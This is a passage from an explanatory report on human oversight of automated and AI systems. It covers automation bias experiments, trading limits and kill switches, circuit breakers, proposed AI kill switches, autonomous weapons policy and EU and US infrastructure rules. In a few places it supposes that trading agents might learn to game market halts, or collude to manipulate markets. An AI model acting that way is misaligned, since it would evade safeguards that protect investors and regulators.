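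A little familiarity with AI may make people more likely to defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle and 22% for the most familiar. These figures include changes that corrected a mistake, and they compare different people, so they do not show that a short course on AI would be harmful.

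Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested specialists on tasks that suited their expertise, whereas five of the nine that found it tested paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on supervising AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual.

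### Supervising an AI agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to real supervision by asking 36 people to oversee an AI agent that wrote computer code. Of each person's six tasks, two had correct code, two had an error that the automatic checks caught, and two had an error that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

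Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence was therefore a poor indicator of whether the work was right.

Skill in the underlying task mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills that automation lets them stop practising. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the error, so the gap does not prove that longer checking would have found more.

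### What improves supervision

Kahn and colleagues told participants that some advisers had been extensively tested and others were still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other kind. For the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment shows that cadets used the information, but not that it reduced their errors. The Air Force's target-recognition test suggests that showing a trained model's own confidence could even increase errors on unfamiliar inputs.

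Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received this feedback, so practice on the task may explain part of the rise.

The effect of seeing the agent fail seems to have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Overall, they fixed about the same share before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives reason to doubt that occasional drills keep people alert. Making the real system fail more often would not be a good substitute, because operators would stop trusting it, as Bainbridge warned.

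**Handling many alarms.** *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes rules that sorted 10,453 automated warnings by severity and sent only 243 to people. If each warning takes two minutes to review, this would cut the work from about 348 hours to about 8. The paper does not show that people caught more errors, and reviewers would not see a serious fault that the rules had classed as minor. Sorting also helps less when many urgent alarms arrive together, as Waymo's requests did in the San Francisco blackout. There appears to be little measured evidence on how many supervisors such a surge requires.

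People may catch more of a system's errors when they have independent information to check its advice against. When Holbrook's robot disagreed with people who had no such information, they reversed most of their answers. Participants in the aircraft task, who could compare the picture with a guide, followed wrong advice much less often. The tasks and participants differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

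Checking a computer also adds to the operator's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators had to check it while still making every decision themselves. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors even after the researchers took it away.

### When approval is more than a formality

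Supporters of human approval argue that some decisions require judgement and that a person must be responsible for them. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) wants military AI to support human agency in decisions to use force. Major General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force made the practical argument that operators can check AI on narrow tasks because they have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

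Critics reply that this control is often nominal. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy report, argues that short decision times and automation bias lead supervisors with a veto to approve the system's decisions without properly checking them. Küsters and Conradie (2026) make a similar argument about targeting in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, and also blame incentives and the systems' opacity.

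Human reviewers can end up rubber-stamping a system's recommendations simply because there are too many to check. If a system recommends 1,000 targets a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all requires about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Two people would have less than a minute for each recommendation, however conscientious they were.

Even with enough time, a supervisor can make results worse by blocking correct actions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the term "synergy" for the ideal, in which people correct a system's errors, rely on it when it is right and so outperform either working alone. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and v the share of its correct actions that the supervisor wrongly blocks. Supervision reduces the total number of errors only if

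c × e > v × (1 − e)

Suppose the supervisor corrects 40% of errors, about the rate in the coding experiment. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, supervision helps only if the supervisor blocks fewer than about 0.4% of correct actions. If unfamiliar conditions raise the error rate to 20%, the limit rises to 10%. Supervision is most valuable when conditions have changed, but by then the supervisor may have stopped checking after a long run of correct results.

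The balance also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a wrongful strike is 100 times as harmful as cancelling a justified one, a supervisor facing the 1% error rate could block up to about 40% of justified strikes and still reduce the total harm. The case for human approval is therefore much stronger for planned attacks on buildings, where a delay is often tolerable and staff can consult recent images, than for shooting down incoming missiles, where blocking a correct interception can lead to as many deaths as allowing a mistaken one.

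Human approval of a system's actions is most useful when the person has time, relevant skill, a separate source of information and real freedom to refuse. Without these, people can contribute more by setting limits beforehand and stopping the whole system when they see a pattern of errors.

Requiring operators to approve recommendations they cannot properly check can lead to the wrong person being blamed. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. An operator with a few seconds to decide and no outside information is in that position. The managers or commanders who decided how many recommendations each operator must check had more time and more control over the outcome.

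## Trading limits, halts and kill switches

Trading programs work too fast for people to approve each order, so financial regulators require firms and exchanges to set limits in advance and have ways to stop trading. These safeguards apply to both trained models and hand-written programs because they respond to orders and prices, not to how a program reached its decision.

### One faulty order and the safeguards it meets

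An order has to pass the firm's own checks before it reaches an exchange, which applies further ones. In the United States, the main safeguards are:

| Safeguard | Who applies it | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Trading firm or its broker | An order exceeds the firm's limit on price, size or value | The order never leaves the firm |
| Kill switch | Trading firm | Staff or software detect a fault | Cancels all orders that have not yet traded |
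| Price band | Exchanges | An order would trade more than 5% from the share's average price over the last five minutes | The trade cannot take place at that price |
| Single-stock pause | Exchanges | The best price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Trading in the share stops for at least five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |

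The 5% band covers large companies' shares priced above $3, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. Most smaller companies' shares above $3 have a 10% band. The 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.

Suppose a program is meant to sell 10,000 shares of a large company at about $100 each, but a fault makes it try to sell a million. A $5 million limit on the value of each order would block the sale if the program placed it as a single $100 million order. But if the program splits the sale into 2,000 orders of 500 shares, each order is worth about $50,000 and passes.

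These orders use up the available buyers at the exchange, and the price falls. If the five-minute average is $100, no trade can take place below $95. When the price has been stuck at $95 for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading, which gives the firm's staff at least five minutes to find the fault and use the kill switch. The kill switch cannot recover the shares already sold. If nobody uses it and the share reopens at $95, the new lower limit is $90.25 and the selling can continue.

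The market-wide circuit breaker would not help when only one company's shares fall. If the company makes up 0.5% of the S&P 500, a 10% fall in its shares lowers the index by only 0.05%. Price bands can also miss a slow error, because the average they use falls along with the price. A share that drops from $100 by $1 a minute stays only about $2.50 below its five-minute average, so it could lose 20% in 20 minutes without triggering a trading pause.

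Exchanges in the EU and Britain also pause trading in individual shares after large price moves, but each exchange sets its own thresholds. Neither the EU nor Britain has a single market-wide trigger like the American one.

### What the rules require of firms

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 six months after the Flash Crash. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The rule gives no dollar figures, so protection depends on how well each broker chooses its limits. Knight Capital was already subject to the rule when its router failed.

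The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since 2018, and Britain copied it into its own law when it left the EU. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how many times a strategy can repeat itself before a person has to switch it back on. The repetition limit is aimed at faults like Knight's. Firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time and have a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

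ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing in February 2026 on how national authorities should supervise these rules (ESMA, 2026). Firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order proceed. ESMA also expects firms to apply their limits to the original order, to each of the smaller orders it is split into and to the running total. Limits applied this way would have stopped the million-share sale in the example above.

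ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer chooses any feature of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a trader authorises the order. A program that only points out an opportunity, leaving the trader to decide and place the order, is outside the definition. The rules on algorithmic trading therefore cover some systems at the "act after approval" level of control authority as well as those with more freedom.

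### What ESMA expects of AI

Neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. ESMA explains how the existing rules apply to AI. Firms should cover their use of AI in the validation report they must write each year and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. This standard is hard to meet because few of the British firms surveyed had a deep technical understanding of the systems they bought.

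Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA says they should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. For example, 20 updates that each increase a program's typical order size by 2% would together increase it by 49%.

The stress tests mainly check capacity. A firm must show that its systems can process twice the highest volume of messages and trades they handled in the previous six months. A program could pass this test and still sell at the worst moment. RTS 6 also requires algorithms to keep working in stressed markets. Firms must analyse how their algorithms would behave in various scenarios, but they largely choose the scenarios themselves. A model with no crises in its training data could therefore pass if its developers also left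 the relevant crisis out of the tests.

ESMA expects firms to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions. This helps with lasting changes, such as weeks of high volatility, but a crash may be over before firms can retest.

### The Citigroup order

ESMA's guidance on pre-trade controls followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices on May 2, 2022, which began with a mistake at Citigroup's London trading business. According to the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the order incorrectly and created one worth $444 billion.

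Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader had received a pop-up with a long list of warnings, but the software let him override them without scrolling through them all. Citigroup's real-time monitoring was also too slow to escalate alerts. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges.

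Citigroup lost about $48 million, and in 2024 the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. They found that the firm lacked some hard blocks and had set other controls badly. No trained model was involved. A person made the original mistake and the algorithm carried it out, as a program would carry out a trained model's faulty output. A control that did work kept the $255 billion from reaching the market.

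### Three tests of market halts

On August 24, 2015, US share prices plunged at the opening after steep falls in China. The S&P 500 fell by just over 5%, too little to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, but exchanges imposed 1,278 single-stock pauses. SEC staff found that nearly a fifth of exchange-traded funds and similar products traded at least 20% below their previous close, compared with fewer than one in twenty company shares. The pauses contributed to this gap by making funds hard to price. Price bands also limit rises, so some pauses delayed a recovery. Exchanges later changed the rules so that a pause continues if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance.

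China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index hit the 5% limit in the early afternoon and the 7% limit about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it hit the 5% limit within 13 minutes of the opening and the 7% limit about two minutes after the pause, so investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

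The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from trading until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second causes only another 15-minute halt. But investors also had reasons to sell besides the circuit breaker. China's currency was weakening, and they expected large shareholders to start selling when a temporary ban on their sales expired.

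The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the halt (Eastern) | S&P 500's change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market. That is plausible, but on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The Federal Reserve and the US government also took emergency measures during those weeks, so the effect of a 15-minute halt is hard to isolate.

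### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may make a halt more likely if traders rush to sell before it stops them. This is called the magnet effect. Suppose an investor has to raise cash today. Selling everything immediately gets her a price 0.5% lower than selling gradually over the next hour. A halt before she finished would cost her 2%. If the chance of a halt in that hour is q, selling gradually costs her 2q% on average, so she sells immediately once q is above 25%. Her sale lowers the price and raises q for everyone else. Investors in the simulated mutual fund had a similar incentive to leave before the others.

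The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized the argument in a 1994 paper in the *Journal of Finance*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a related conclusion with a more detailed mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, a circuit breaker narrows the day's price range but increases volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

The effect is hard to measure because a market that has almost reached a threshold is likely to reach it anyway. If an index moves at random in tiny steps, it has a 50% chance of falling to −7% before it returns to zero when it starts from −3.5%, and a 90% chance when it starts from −6.3%. A researcher who counted only how often the index reached the threshold might mistake random movement for panic. Better studies test whether prices move faster as they approach the threshold.

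In 2003, Cho, Russell and colleagues looked for a magnet effect, in which prices accelerate towards a limit as they approach it, using data from Taiwan, where a share's price could not move more than 7% in a day. They found the effect near the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. In 2007, Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to an auction lasting about five minutes. One likely explanation for the difference is how long the restriction lasts. Traders have more reason to rush if they may be unable to trade until the next day than if trading will resume in five minutes. This would also fit the rapid second falls in China.

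The exchanges' working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. But three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, the one on March 16 almost immediately, so traders had hardly any time to rush to trade before trading stopped. Only March 18 offers a reasonable test, and one day is not enough to rule the effect out.

None of these studies tested how trained models behave near a threshold. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on many simulated halts might learn to sell just before them, as the agents described earlier learned to exploit trend followers. An agent trained only on calm markets would not have encountered halts, and its behaviour when trading resumed could be hard to predict.

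### Proposals for an AI kill switch

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that "deep trading agents" could collude or worsen volatility, and said heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

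In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Breeden, 2026). She listed this among several options to explore, including building public policy goals into AI agents' objectives, but did not call for it or suggest what should trigger it. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does.

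The Bank of England is studying the question with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Their Project Logos has agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. According to Breeden, the aim is to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. The work could also help the Bank answer Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank denied the accusation in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

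Concerns became more prominent in November. On the 12th, Jakubowski reported Hall's latest warning about trading agents, mentioned earlier. On the 16th, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

On November 26, the Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considers the use of such agents in systemically important financial functions limited so far, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give them more authority. The committee also noted that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and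 investments even if each agent worked as intended. A kill switch that responded only to malfunctions would not trigger in that case.

British regulators are not seeking new legal powers yet. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October that the priority was to use existing powers fully, according to Legal 500. But the FCA will extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how often trading models fail and how often firms stop them in time.

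### Objections to halting AI trading

A halt can keep investors from selling when they need cash. A pause that protects other investors from a panic could push a fund into default if it must sell assets to repay a loan by noon. This is an argument for short halts with a known end, since investors can plan for a 15-minute pause more easily than for an early closure like the one in China on January 7, 2016.

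A halt can also shift selling to other markets. The market-wide halts in the US cover all of its stock exchanges, but an investor who cannot sell US shares might sell European shares, gold or cryptocurrency instead. AI agents could make this worse if they can search many markets and act faster than people. Halts on share trading would also not stop AI agents from moving customers' deposits out of a bank, which CNA reports was another of Barr's concerns.

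The hardest problem for an AI-only kill switch is deciding which orders to stop. EU rules require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but the record does not show whether that algorithm was trained or hand-written. Regulators could add a label, but many systems would still be hard to classify. ESMA describes firms that use AI to generate trading signals and conventional algorithms to turn those signals into orders, often with no human intervention. A switch that stopped only orders generated directly by a trained model would miss these firms' orders, while one that stopped every order AI had influenced could stop much of the market.

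Stopping AI programs could also deepen a crash if many of them are buying. Suppose there are orders to sell 100,000 shares and to buy 100,000, and AI programs placed 30% of the sell orders and 50% of the buy orders. Stopping the programs would leave orders to sell 70,000 shares and to buy only 50,000. The firms that stopped their systems during the Flash Crash had a similar effect.

A narrower option would be to switch off one faulty model at every firm that uses it, while other AI programs keep trading. This would address Danielsson's concern about many firms depending on the same model. Regulators would need to know which firms use the model and for what, and the firms would need a fallback that did not require them all to sell or withdraw at once. An ordinary circuit breaker does not require this information because it responds to falling prices, whatever the cause.

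## Rules for weapons and for infrastructure

Financial regulators rely mainly on limits and halts that take effect while a program is trading. Nobody can pause a battle or a power grid while engineers look for a fault, so the rules for weapons and infrastructure focus more on what developers must demonstrate before a system is used.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 binds the US Defense Department, but it is a policy, not a law, so the department can rewrite it. It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every attack. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, the appropriate judgment might be deciding when to switch it on.

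The 2023 text, listed in the AGORA database of AI rules as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The main purpose of the tests is to prevent unintended engagements. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the earlier version of the directive defined these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not intend to target.

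Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before use. A weapon that already has approval needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule on distribution shift. For example, a drone approved for finding tanks in open desert could need a new review before being used to find them in towns, even if its software stayed the same.

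The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to most supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases from incoming attacks. A Patriot battery would probably be exempt, though its developers would still have to test it. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed the review by 2019. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report such waivers, under a provision listed in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

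### The 2026 revision and the pressure for speed

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

The memorandum's stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules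 into law. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Other Pentagon documents already support faster approval and more autonomy. Targeting doctrine approved in April describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which corresponds to the "act unless vetoed" level of control authority. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice.

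In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and legal reviews within ten days. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon, which is reasonable for troops under drone attack. But the armed services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. How well this rule works for trained models depends on whether officials treat a new location or a new type of enemy drone as a material change.

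The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The principles are not binding, and some projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, but the three uncertain answers are a concern because an armed force would rely on monitoring to discover that conditions had moved away from the training data.

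### Unpredictable weapons and the laws of war

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. They may not use weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Most of these rules are in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

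An attacker does not have to predict every effect exactly. Artillery crews don't know where each shell will land, but firing tests tell them how widely the shells scatter. A trained model's errors are harder to predict because they depend on what is in the area and how closely it resembles the training data.

Suppose a group of drones attacks 90% of the tanks it finds and mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks:

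| Area | Tanks present | Tractors present | Tanks attacked | Tractors attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front | 10 | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Farmland behind it | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 10 |

A commander with these figures could see that sending the drones over the farmland would probably be unlawful. But if the 1% error rate came from tests in a desert and the true rate near the front is 10%, the drones would attack 10 tractors there too, and the commander would have judged the attack using the wrong error rate. An unknown error rate is therefore the greatest legal difficulty, because a commander can allow for a known one.

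Limits on time and area help because they reduce how much can change after the commander's decision. A weapon that spends ten minutes searching a field soldiers have just observed is less likely to encounter something unexpected than one that spends a day searching a whole district. The laws of war do not set a maximum error rate, search time or area, and the dispute over a treaty is largely about whether states need more specific rules.

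### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ran in Geneva from November 16 to the morning of November 21. Beforehand, a group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Their September talks had been difficult. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that countries would agree on international rules at all.

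The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028, they are to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The agreement itself creates no new restrictions (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

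Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. More than 100 states had supported new law, arguing that these weapons raise entirely new problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

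**Campaign groups.** Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a ban on some autonomous weapons and controls on the rest (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They argued that armed forces are already testing and deploying these weapons, and that rules will be harder to introduce once their use is routine. They also fear that nobody will be held accountable for unlawful killings.

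The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others. It argues that attackers who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules protecting civilians. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

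The United States and Russia led the opposition to a binding mandate. Both have long argued that the existing laws of war are adequate. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States added that autonomous functions could reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate, so a broad ban might prevent such improvements. Another objection is that compliance with any treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

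The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty weakened their text through the final night. They replaced "protocol" with "instrument" and, after Russia objected, "negotiate" with "elaborate". They also removed references to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold supports binding rules and drew partly on what delegates said about closed meetings. The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

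Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Supporters could also pursue one in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and three of the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, have never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A new treaty without them could still influence other armies and arms suppliers.

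### How the EU AI Act treats infrastructure

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's explanatory text gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

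The Act's definition of AI covers trained models and some expert systems, but not software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not have applied to the generator protection involved in the Iberian blackout. It also doesn't automatically cover every trained model at a utility. A demand forecast used only to reduce fuel costs is probably not a safety component, but one used to decide how much emergency capacity to keep might be.

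The Act is less clear about a trained model that runs a grid. Its explanatory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. On a narrow reading, an alarm that monitors the grid would be high-risk, but the main controller would not. That reading would defeat much of the Act's purpose, because the controller could do more damage than the alarm.

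The Act imposes four main duties on the providers of high-risk systems that are relevant here:

- **Data:** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them.
- **Accuracy:** The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it.
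- **Robustness:** The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, which may require a backup. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become its future training data.
- **Human oversight:** Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone may not prevent it.

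These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products regulated under other EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a utility could run an older model for years without meeting the new standards.

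The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a water utility, the Act can apply to the utility's use of it but not to the army's.

### American rules for industrial systems, grids and driverless cars

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in infrastructure. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published nonbinding guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, with Australian and other partners in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps and turbines. The guidance recommends that people remain responsible for safety decisions and that operators keep a way to run the process if the AI fails. It also advises against using large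 language models to make safety decisions.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the electric grid, which a federal regulator approves. These standards require certified control-room staff and plans for the loss of major equipment, whatever software a company uses. NERC has published advice on machine learning in control rooms, but no binding standard appears to exist specifically for trained models.

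Driverless cars face stricter rules in some states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use. Companies must state the conditions in which their cars are designed to operate, and the department can restrict or suspend a permit, as it did when it ordered Waymo off the freeways. Companies that carry passengers also need permission from the state's utilities commission. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. The law addresses one of the problems in the San Francisco blackout, but a car that has already stalled may not be able to leave.

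| US rule or guidance | Binding? |
|---|---|
| CISA's principles for AI in industrial control | No |
| NERC's reliability standards | Yes, for companies that run or use the main grid, but not specific to AI |
| NERC's advice on machine learning | No |
| Homeland Security's AI directive | Yes, but only for the department's own use of AI |
| California's driverless-car permits | Yes |
| Federal vehicle safety standards and crash reporting | Yes, but companies need no federal permit before using driverless cars that meet the standards |

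The directive in the table requires human oversight when the Department of Homeland Security's AI has significant effects on matters such as critical infrastructure. But the department's chief AI officer can now waive the directive's requirements, including bans on certain uses, if other laws and government policies allow this (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). The directive places no duties on private power or water companies.

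### When are data on rare events "sufficiently representative"?

The EU's requirement that data be representative is hardest to meet for the events that matter most. The Act judges data by the system's purpose, so if a utility wants a trained model to recognise a developing blackout and respond, the training data should represent the range of possible emergencies. Ten years of the utility's records might contain only two blackouts. That would accurately reflect how rare blackouts are in daily operation, but two examples are unlikely to cover the range of emergencies the model could face.

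One way to estimate how much of that range is missing comes from wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose the utility has records of 20 serious disturbances, and 12 of them had a cause that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is then 12/20, or about 60%. If the utility pooled its records with those of similar companies and found that 80 of 800 disturbances had a unique cause, the estimate would fall to 10%.

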